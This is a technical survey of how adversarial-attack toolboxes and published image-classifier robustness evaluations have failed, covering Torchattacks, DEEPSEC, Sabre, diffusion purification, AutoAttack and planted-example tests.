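APGD in Torchattacks failed silently in the main CIFAR-10 runs, which processed images in batches of 128. It stopped after one forward pass and never computed a gradient. Its recorded success rate of 5.2% on the undefended model counted only images that the model had misclassified before the attack. With one image per batch, the same attack scored 98.5 and tied for first place with the original and AdvLib versions. The fault therefore lies in the batch processing, either in Torchattacks or in the code that connects it to the benchmark.

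The published scores don't reflect this failure. An attack that never succeeds should have an optimality of 0, but the tables give the stopped runs scores between 56 and 71. Scores for other versions with low success rates also need caution. DeepRobust's ℓ2 PGD averages 59, but its success rate on one adversarially trained model was 9.5%, and 7.6% of the images were already misclassified before the attack. With no limit on the size of the change, a working attack should succeed on nearly every image. Readers should check the success rate and the number of passes before they trust a score.

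### What a high score means

The best attacks come close to the envelope. σ-zero, an ℓ0 attack, scores 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet, and a targeted form of APGD scores 97.6 and 99.2 under ℓ∞. No attack reaches 100, so each misses some smaller changes that another attack finds. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size.

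But the envelope includes only the tested attacks' results. If a new attack lowered the envelope's area from 0.03 to 0.02 in the earlier example, with $\varepsilon_0$ unchanged, the old attack's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.64 even though its code and results hadn't changed. An attack that scores 99 is close to the best of the tested attacks, but all of them may be far from the true minimum.

A single difficult image can also change the scores. Suppose one image in 10,000 needs a change of 0.2 to be misclassified, while 0.1 is still enough for every other image. The box doubles in area to 0.18, and the areas under the two curves hardly change. The attack's score rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although the attack hasn't improved. This dependence on the hardest image makes the score less reliable for comparing attacks across different models, a use that Cinà and colleagues propose.

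The score also covers the whole range of ε, while most robustness claims concern one value. An attack could have the better average and still break fewer images at 8/255. Anyone choosing an attack for a particular threat model should look at the accuracy curves near the ε that the threat model specifies.

Finally, several of the leading entries come from the benchmark's own team. Cinà co-invented σ-zero, Pintor co-invented FMN, and Rony co-invented DDN and wrote AdvLib. The code is public, so others can check the results, and some of AdvLib's attacks rank near the bottom. An independent rerun would still be valuable, particularly because default settings affect the results so much and the team knows its own defaults best.

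### Later versions and the leaderboard

The conference paper appeared in April 2025, and Cinà and colleagues promised a regularly updated leaderboard. New attacks change the envelope, so the leaderboard's ranks and scores can differ from the published ones quoted here.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, June 2025) summarises the results for a wider audience without new experiments. It repeats the contrast between APGD scores of 90.9 and 26 but credits the higher score to AdvLib, while the conference paper credits it to the original code. The error is minor because both implementations score above 90 on the undefended model, but anyone quoting the number should use the conference paper's attribution.

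The benchmark's code is now available as a package, which *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues) describes as a more modular form of the same framework. Every attack receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the true labels, and must return images on the same scale. This removes two common causes of disagreement between toolboxes. The package can run, for example, ART's PGD and the original APGD on the same model with a few lines of code. It is still incomplete. Version 1.0.9 lists DeepRobust's DeepFool as not yet functional, and DeepRobust works only with Python 3.9.

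### Smaller comparisons by toolbox developers

Toolbox developers have also published comparisons, but on far fewer images. Kim's comparison of Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART used 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. A test that small can reveal a badly broken attack but not a difference of one or two points.

In the SecML-Torch tutorial, Foolbox's ℓ∞ PGD did worse than two other versions on five images, especially in the targeted attack. A general weakness in Foolbox's untargeted search is unlikely, because its ℓ∞ PGD scores within six points of AdvLib's in AttackBench on each of the four models in the first table. Foolbox could still have a weakness that AttackBench would miss, because the benchmark's wrapper would record any success that Foolbox found and then discarded, and AttackBench didn't run targeted PGD.

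### Black-box attacks in a single codebase

The largest comparison of black-box attacks, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), takes the opposite approach. It rewrote 59 attacks in one codebase and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Of these attacks, 29 query the target model. The other 30 are transfer attacks, which create an adversarial example on a substitute model and then try it on the target.

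Each query attack combines four interchangeable blocks, which choose a starting point, query the model, propose a change and decide whether to accept it. Because the attacks share so much code, differences in their results are more likely to come from the algorithms than from programming details. CISA did best when the model returned only a label, and MCG did best when it returned probabilities. SIA did best among untargeted transfer attacks, and the Bayesian Attack did best among targeted ones.

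Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the border between two classes take more queries to attack, so query counts from two toolboxes are comparable only if both attack the same images, as in a white-box cross-check.

A single codebase can't show how much implementations differ, and a mistake in rewriting an attack could lower its ranking. CISA's lead over an older method depends on both rewrites being faithful. Running each rewrite alongside the original code would check this, as AttackBench does for white-box attacks.

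## Which published robustness results failed when their code was checked?

Several researchers have rerun the code behind published robustness claims and measured how much of the reported robustness survived. DEEPSEC, a survey of attacks and defences, used weak attacks. In Sabre, a defence from 2024, and in defences built on diffusion models, the attacks failed mostly because the defended model gave them a misleading gradient. A second toolbox can expose a weak attack, but it can't correct a misleading gradient because it receives the same one.

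### DEEPSEC's weak attacks

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They had rewritten many published attacks and defences to fit a single interface and compared them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each.

The table compares DEEPSEC's success rates with Carlini's figures. FGSM, BIM and PGD ran on MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, which limits how much each pixel can change. JSMA, the saliency map attack, instead limits how many pixels change.

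| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The CleverHans version |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published results |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published results |

The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same model. The BIM and PGD figures come from earlier work on other models, so differences between the models could explain part of those gaps.

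An unfinished draft of the critique describes how Carlini first tested FGSM. DEEPSEC's model was in PyTorch and CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow, so he loaded the weights into a TensorFlow copy. The two models gave the same predictions with the same confidence on every training and test image. He then created adversarial examples with CleverHans and ran the original PyTorch model on the saved images, which ruled out the possibility that they fooled only the copy. The test showed that DEEPSEC's FGSM attack was weak, but the draft doesn't identify the mistake in its code.

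Chance can't explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and measured an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, but 66% is almost five above it. Ling and colleagues published no error bars, and Carlini notes that many of the differences between attacks in their table may not be statistically significant. If two attacks both vary this much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so a gap of less than about 19 points could be due to chance.

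Plain FGSM has no random component, so it should give the same result every time on a fixed model and fixed images. Drawing a new sample of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. The 6.8-point spread suggests that something else in the code was random, for example because the model was left in training mode, although Carlini doesn't name a cause.

### DEEPSEC's other errors and its developers' reply

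Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples on an undefended model, kept the ones that worked, and tested the defended models on those. This is a transfer attack, a much weaker test than a white-box attack on the defended models themselves.

It also distorted the comparison between attacks. LLC is a single-step attack that targets the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC is its multi-step version. On CIFAR-10, LLC fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled a model defended with PGD adversarial training. ILLC fooled the undefended model on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those also fooled the defended model. ILLC therefore fooled the defended model on 163 images and LLC on about 52, even though LLC's percentage is more than twice as high.

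In the GitHub discussion *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), Carlini listed three ways that DEEPSEC's code for the PGD adversarial training defence departed from the original method. The code trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered images instead of altered ones only, used a much smaller network than the method calls for, and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. Possibly as a result, Ling and colleagues found that a simpler form of adversarial training worked better, which contradicted earlier research.

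The owner of the DEEPSEC repository admitted the first mistake and promised to fix it, but argued that it shouldn't weaken the defence because the unaltered images are within the permitted region. The owner defended the other two choices as fair, since every defence used the same network and training schedule. Mądry, whose group developed the method, replied that mixing in unaltered images does make models less robust. He accepted that a fixed network could allow a valid comparison, but only if the developers retuned the other settings to suit it. Without that retuning, DEEPSEC's result applies to a weakened version of the defence.

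In a second discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the owner pointed out that the DEEPSEC paper does say it assumes the attacker is unaware of any defence. Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should state this restriction too. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defences withstand white-box attacks.

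Neither reply dealt with the attacks' low success rates. Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference where the DEEPSEC paper appeared. The repository's code last changed on 21 May 2019, and Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* page still listed 15 open issues in August 2024.

Checking against a second toolbox would have revealed the weak attacks. CleverHans already contained correct public versions, and a single FGSM run on the same model would have shown a gap of more than 30 points. Carlini considers clean-room reimplementations extremely valuable if their developers then compare them with existing code, which Ling and colleagues hadn't done. But a second toolbox would not have exposed the faulty adversarial training, and if the evaluators had replayed the toolbox's examples in the same way, they would still have been measuring transfer.

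### Sabre and the grey-image limit

Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at IEEE S&P 2024, filters each input to remove adversarial noise and then passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code.

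Diallo and Patras's published graph for MNIST already showed an impossibly high accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Carlini's blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) gives the value as over 60%, while his technical paper uses 92.66%, an estimate that GPT-4 read from the graph. Either value is far too high, because that budget lets an attacker turn every test image the same uniform grey.

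Let $s_k$ be the share of test images that belong to class $k$, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the model answers $k$ when it receives the grey picture. Its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_k s_k q_k \;\le\; \max_k s_k.$$

A model that gives the same answer for every image is right only on images of that class. If the ten digits in MNIST were equally common, its accuracy would be 10%. They are only roughly equal in number, so the maximum is slightly higher, but no defence can bring such a model's accuracy anywhere near 60%.

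Diallo and Patras replied that this reasoning is "theoretically sound" but "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is true of a gradient-based search, but making a grey image requires no search. If their attacks did worse than a method that uses neither the model nor the image, the high accuracy reflects the weakness of the attacks.

DEEPSEC's tables also include budgets of 0.5 and 0.6. The IEEE S&P 2023 paper on another defence reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time with a budget of 2.5. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

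Sabre also appeared to be more accurate under attack than without one, scoring 95.68% under twenty-step PGD and 83.57% with no attack on a dataset of spoken commands. Diallo and Patras explained that the filter removes noise from all inputs, including natural noise in the unaltered recordings. Carlini answered that leaving the input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than any they had used. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered inputs.

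A weak baseline also made Sabre look better. Diallo and Patras reported that attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against ordinary adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with about 11% in the original research on adversarial training. They attributed the difference to training with seven-step PGD instead of forty-step PGD.

### How the wrapper misled the attack

Some preprocessing, such as rounding, causes gradient masking because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works around this. It runs the real preprocessing on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it uses the gradient of a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged.

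If $p$ is the preprocessing and $u = p(x)$ is the filtered image, the correct gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = J_p(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L,$$

where the matrix $J_p$ records how each filtered pixel responds to each input pixel. BPDA in this form replaces $J_p$ with the identity matrix, as if the filter did nothing. For rounding, that is a sensible approximation. But Sabre's filter was already differentiable, so the BPDA wrapper in its code discarded a useful gradient.

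Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the gradient at the filtered image is 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. With the wrapper, the attack raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. Their average doesn't change, so the attack has no effect. The correct gradient is 1 for both input pixels. An attack that uses it raises both pixels by ε, so their average rises by ε and the loss rises by about 2ε.

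Diallo and Patras said they had used BPDA only to make sure the code was differentiable. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper and reran their evaluation, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 also fell to 0%.

### Four releases of one defence

Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and released new code, which Carlini broke as well. They went on to release two more versions.

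| Release | What misled PGD | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A wrapper hid a useful gradient | Removed the wrapper | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A rounding function had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added a BPDA wrapper around it | 21% attack success on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third, late May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels gave a zero gradient | Skipped the rounding during the attack only | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
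| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Unexplained, but PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The second release rounded each pixel before filtering it. Its rounding function was meant to be differentiable, but it sloped slightly downwards between jumps. The gradient was therefore negative almost everywhere, even though the output rose over a large range, so PGD moved away from the adversarial examples.

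The low success rate on MNIST in the second release reflects some real protection. With the recommended settings, the code rounded every pixel to fully black or fully white, and a change of 0.3 can't push MNIST's nearly black and nearly white pixels past the midpoint. But rounding alone had allowed 13% attack success in earlier research, so Sabre did worse than one of its own components. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place, the attack succeeded every time.

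The CIFAR-10 result for that release is weaker evidence, because Carlini had to train the model himself with the published code. He had emailed Diallo and Patras six times in six weeks for details of a further fix and asked the conference chairs for help. The third release included a trained CIFAR-10 model, so he could test Diallo and Patras's own weights.

The rounding did not appear in the original paper. Carlini says that Diallo and Patras first told him it was a necessary part of the defence, which they had left out by accident. They later removed it and said that the fourth release matched the original experiments. Carlini doubts this because the released evaluation gave 100% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while the paper reported 93%. He sent them adversarial examples to test on the fourth release, but they had not agreed to do so. The code changes are public, but the only account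 of these exchanges is Carlini's, because the published reply from Diallo and Patras covers his criticisms of the evaluation and not the attacks on each release.

Carlini also disagreed with Diallo and Patras about what counts as an adaptive attack. Diallo and Patras used the term to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and said that designing an attack specifically for Sabre was outside the paper's scope. Carlini defended the usual meaning, an attack designed to break a particular defence. By that definition, even removing the wrapper was an adaptive attack, though it required no new algorithm.

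A second toolbox would probably not have caught the original fault, because the wrapper was part of the defence's own code. Gradient attacks from Foolbox, ART and CleverHans would all have received the same misleading gradient, and their agreement would have made Sabre look more secure. An attack that uses no gradients would have avoided the problem. Carlini criticises Diallo and Patras for not running one, but they list AutoAttack among their attacks, and its standard version includes the gradient-free Square Attack. It's unclear whether they ran that part or, if they did, why it didn't expose the weakness.

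Reimplementing the preprocessing from the paper, without the wrapper, would have been a more useful cross-check, because the two versions would have given different input gradients. Evaluators can also test a gradient by changing one pixel slightly and measuring how the loss changes. In the averaging example, raising the second pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01, but the wrapper's gradient implies a fall of 0.01. This test would not have exposed the rounding function in the second release, because that function's gradient was correct for tiny changes. The evaluator would have had to change the pixel by more than one rounding interval to see the output rise.

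### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an input to mask any adversarial change, then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to denoise images. The result is then classified. Two well-known versions are DiffPure and GDMP, which guides each denoising step with the original input. The papers that introduced them reported robust accuracies of 70.64% and 90.10%, respectively, on CIFAR-10.

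A white-box attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and there can be several hundred. Storing all the intermediate calculations takes too much memory, so researchers have used several workarounds:

- BPDA skips the purification on the backward pass.
- The adjoint method, which DiffPure's developers used, solves a second equation to estimate the gradient.
- The surrogate method runs the purification with fewer, longer steps.
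- Checkpointing saves only the image after each step and repeats the other calculations when the backward pass needs them. It gives the exact gradient if the repeated calculations match the originals.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether BPDA and the adjoint method were strong enough to test diffusion-based purification defences. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later experiments found DiffPure's original result to be an overestimate. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used PGD with exact gradients and measured robust accuracy of 55.96% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. *ADBM* (2024) also used the full gradient, averaged it over many random runs, and measured 45.83% for DiffPure.

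But the code for these exact gradients could be wrong too. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined existing checkpointing code and found five problems:

1. Because purification is random, an attack has to average the gradient over several runs. AutoAttack and similar tools processed the runs one at a time, so researchers used too few and the average was unreliable.
2. Rounding in torchsde, a library for solving the equations, could make the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
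3. The repeated calculations could use different random noise. This has little effect on DiffPure but can bias the gradient for guided methods.
4. The code ignored the gradient that passes through the guidance. That guidance often involves a gradient itself, so the attacker needs a second derivative, which software doesn't compute by default.
5. The code for one attack, DiffHammer, used a form of the surrogate method instead of exact gradients and implemented it incorrectly.

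In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) were themselves trying to correct earlier evaluations. They argued that testing only one random purification of each adversarial image makes a defence look too strong, because an attacker can submit the same image again. They therefore counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly after every one of several purifications, typically ten.

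Kassis and colleagues adopted this rule and reran the attacks with their own gradient code, DiffGrad. The table shows robust accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The figures for the earlier code come from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Earlier code | DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure | Standard attack with full gradient | 36.91% | 17.19% |
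| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% |
| GDMP | Standard attack with full gradient | 31.05% | 7.03% |

Accuracy fell by at least half in every row. The standard attack changed from PGD in the earlier code to AutoAttack in the new test, so the DiffAttack and DiffHammer rows are better evidence about the gradients. Small differences within the last column mean little because the test used only 256 images. The 3.12-point difference between DiffAttack and the standard attack on GDMP, for example, is eight images.

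Kassis and colleagues also tested BPDA, which left 32.81% accuracy on DiffPure and 27.73% on GDMP, both lower than under the standard attack in the earlier code. An attack with exact gradients should normally beat one that ignores the purification, so the lower accuracy under BPDA was a sign that the supposedly exact gradients were wrong, though the two tests also used different attack algorithms.

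The ten-purification rule also lowers accuracy, so Kassis and colleagues separated its effect from that of the gradients by testing only one purification, as in earlier studies. DiffPure's accuracy still fell from the earlier 62.11% to 48.05%, and GDMP's from 24.53% to 19.53%, with only 10 attack steps compared with up to 100 in earlier work. GDMP's accuracy fell much less here because the earlier result came from a correctly implemented surrogate method, which was already fairly effective.

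MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had the largest drop. Its developers had reported 92.67% accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when they included the guidance gradient. Without that gradient, an attacker has almost no information about how changing the input affects the result.

Part of this drop comes from a much stricter test, which counted an image as broken if any of 128 purifications led to an error. If the model misclassifies an image after only 2% of purifications, the chance of at least one error is about 18% in ten tries but about 92% in 128. The second measure, a majority vote over the purified copies, isn't affected by rare errors in this way, and it gave 25.78%, still 67 points below the original claim. The missing gradient therefore mattered a great deal, even if 2.73% exaggerates how often a single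 attempt would succeed.

Developers of newer defences have only partly changed their tests in response. *NADD* (2026), a purification defence, acknowledges that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. It averages gradients over 20 random runs and uses the surrogate method, which it calls the most precise approximation. Kassis and colleagues found that even a correct surrogate gives slightly worse gradients than the exact calculation.

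Running PGD from a second toolbox would have missed most of these errors, because the purification code supplies the gradient to both toolboxes. The exception is the number of random runs, which is partly a limitation of the attack software, so a toolbox that averaged more runs could have successfully attacked more images. Kassis and colleagues found the other faults because they reimplemented the gradient calculation as well as the attacks in DiffBreak. Comparing two versions of that calculation could still miss the timing error, since several earlier teams probably used torchsde and could have made the same mistake.

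## What can agreement between toolboxes not show?

Agreement between two toolboxes shows that their versions of an attack behave alike on one model, but not that the attack suits that model. In the Sabre and diffusion cases, a faulty gradient misdirected every attack that used it, but a defence can also defeat PGD when all the code is correct. Two correct implementations of PGD then fail on the same images, so the cross-check looks successful.

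With the k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence, a tiny change to the image can make the model's scores jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked it with PGD from Foolbox for 400 steps, ten times as many as the defence's inventors had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Running PGD from ART as well would have helped little, because it follows the same gradient.

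Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that running many nearly identical attacks is not useful. For example, BIM differs from PGD only in lacking a random start, so they recommend running one of the two and then a different kind of attack. Versions of PGD from two toolboxes are even more alike than BIM and PGD, so the warning applies to them too.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second attack adds to PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the test images and an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack on 56.28%. Despite these similar totals, each attack succeeded on images that the other missed, and together they reached 58.12%, 1.57 points more than PGD alone. APGD, which is more closely related to PGD, succeeded on nearly every image that PGD did and added only 0.73 points.

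### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons.

| Attack | What it looks for | What it uses | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any error within ε | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | An error in one of nine chosen classes, within ε | Gradient of the DLR loss | 100 steps per class |
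| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches one of nine chosen classes | Gradients of the logits | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | Any error within ε | The model's scores, with no gradient | 5,000 queries |

Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, so a useless gradient doesn't affect it. FAB estimates where the border between two classes lies and moves towards it.

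An attack can fail on a model that another attack breaks completely. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy and targeted APGD with DLR left 0%. On a different model, APGD with cross-entropy left 2.06% and Square left 71.43%. Across all the models, APGD with cross-entropy left up to 89 points more accuracy than the best single attack on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted APGD with DLR. Attacks that leave similar accuracy can also break different images. On one model, FAB left 31.19% and targeted APGD left 33.61%, but all four attacks together left 29.35%.

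In Croce and Hein's 2020 re-evaluation, 48 of 49 models scored below their published accuracies, eight of them by more than 30 points. The other model scored 0.03 points higher, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD. Used alone, targeted APGD gave accuracies below the published values for 45 models, FAB for 39, and APGD with cross-entropy for only 21. Of the attacks used, APGD with cross-entropy is the closest to ordinary PGD, so checking PGD in a second toolbox would probably not have lowered most of the published values.

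They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging each APGD gradient over 20 computations. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that random variation can undo the attack. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than ten percentage points in seven.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. Their results on a k-WTA model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% show why. FAB didn't lower the model's accuracy from the 79.28% measured on unaltered images. APGD lowered it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, and Square lowered it to 20.44%. The four together lowered it to 18.50%, but an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-WTA lowered it to almost zero.

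### Adaptive attacks: the case of k-winners-take-all

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen with techniques that were already well known.

After the 400-step PGD run on k-WTA, a plot of the loss close to ordinary images showed it staying roughly constant, jumping, and staying constant again, all within changes of 0.1% of the input. The gradient describes only the stretch between two jumps, so it contains no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

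Suppose the loss falls by 0.005 over each 0.001 increase in one pixel's value, then jumps up by 0.020 at the end of each such stretch. The gradient is −5 almost everywhere, so PGD lowers the pixel, although raising it would increase the loss by 0.015 per stretch. Comparing the loss 0.01 above and 0.01 below the current value gives the correct upward slope of 15.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the direction of each step from 20,000 random perturbations around the current image, with a standard deviation of 8/255. In 100 steps, this attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained k-WTA model from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. It needs about two million model evaluations per image, a thousand times the number of passes AttackBench allows, so a comparison of toolboxes under a normal query budget could not have found it.

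The paper's text proposes estimating the slope from differences in the loss, but its formula averages the gradients at the random points. In the example above, that average would still be −5. Anyone reimplementing the attack should check the released code to see which method it uses.

Carlini and colleagues showed in *AutoAdvExBench* that AI agents can break some published defences without human help, so Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated now looks too strong. But the agents succeeded by adapting their code to each defence, which a fixed set of attacks can't do.

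### Six warning signs

Pintor and colleagues automated part of the diagnosis. Their six indicators look for signs that a gradient attack has failed for a known reason:

1. Unavailable gradients: the input gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error. The usual fix is BPDA.
2. Unstable predictions: the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image. The fix is to average the gradient over noisy copies.
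3. Silent success: the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different point, as in the last-point error.
4. Incomplete optimisation: the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The attack needs more steps or a different step size.
5. Transfer failure: the image fools a substitute model but not the defended one. The attack should target the whole defence.
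6. Unconstrained failure: the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation. It probably needs a different loss.

Evaluators check the first two on a few images before the attack and the next three after it. If the attack still fails and none of these five indicates a problem, they check the sixth. The fixes for the last two require human judgement, because someone has to choose a loss or a substitute that fits the defence.

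Pintor and colleagues then repeated seven flawed evaluations on 100 images each. The table shows robust accuracy under the original attack, two untuned APGD attacks and the corrected attack.

| Defence | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Attacked the logits directly |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Averaged gradients, kept the best point, added steps |
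| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Averaged gradients, kept the best point, added steps |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Added steps |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | Normalised gradients, added steps |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | Used BPDA and a stronger attack |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | Added steps, avoided the rejection class |

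Defensive distillation and ensemble diversity each needed only one correction, but k-WTA and the detector needed more than one, so their drops can't be credited to a single error. The 9% figure is also not the floor for k-WTA. Two indicators still gave alarms after the corrections, and Tramèr and colleagues' attack, which used much more computation, brought their own k-WTA models to almost zero.

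An alarm doesn't show how wrong a result is. Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published robust models, and the sixth indicator raised an alarm for all of them. They call these evaluations unreliable, but they didn't go on to find a stronger attack. Failing to break an image with no limit on ε is a sign of a poor search, but a better search might hardly change the accuracy at 8/255. The absence of alarms doesn't show that a result is right either, because the indicators cover only known failures.

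### Tests without a second toolbox

The basic checks an evaluator runs on each toolbox before a cross-check can also reveal that an attack doesn't suit the model. Doubling the number of steps shows whether an attack stopped too early. But a success rate that levels off may also mean the search is stuck, as PGD was on k-WTA.

Raising ε is more revealing, particularly if the evaluator removes the limit. An attack should then succeed on every image, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. The original attack on the Weakness into a Strength detector failed this test on eight of ten images.

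An evaluator should also compare gradient attacks with black-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that does better is evidence that the white-box attack is poor. On k-WTA, the black-box attack Square reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the better of the two APGD attacks reduced it to 32.34%. The size of the gap matters, though. On MNIST, Square matched or beat every gradient attack on all nine of Croce and Hein's models, but its lead was often only a point or two. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image too.

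Random noise is an even simpler black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 tries per image. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes on a defence that classifies images with generative models, and a few thousand tries brought its accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The noise itself was unimportant because the defence involves random sampling and misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image until the model made a mistake.

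Evaluators can also weaken the defence on purpose by removing its protective parts, holding its random draws constant or building a model with a known flaw. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the attack or in a part of the model that wasn't meant to protect it. An evaluator using PGD from two toolboxes should run this test on both implementations, because both may fail here too.

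For the few models with a certified bound, a measured accuracy below the bound means there is an error in the attack or the certificate. Certificates can be wrong. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification programs. A measured accuracy far above the bound is inconclusive, because the attack or the proof method may be weak.

### Planted adversarial examples

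All these tests look for signs of trouble in an attack whose correct result is unknown. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead create a model on which the attack ought to succeed. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep every layer of the defended model except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the permitted region and one or more on its boundary.
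3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another, without any mistakes. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Run the original attack on the new model. Each boundary point is a valid adversarial example, so there is always something to find.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to check that the planted examples aren't too easy to find.

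An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does much better than random search. For defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs, the attack must pass two versions of the test. It has to avoid detection in one and trigger the detector in the other, so an attack that ignores the detector can't pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the attacks in thirteen published evaluations could find planted adversarial examples, and eleven of the evaluations failed. One attack succeeded on only 4% of the images, which led them to a mistake in the evaluation code. The developers had not frozen the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. On the real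 defence, accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. A second toolbox attacking the same unfrozen model would have had the same problem.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, random search alone found more than 75% of the planted examples, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test can't detect this error because the new model classifies every original image correctly, so the two labels are identical. A cross-check against Torchattacks could have detected it, since Torchattacks requires the user to supply the label.

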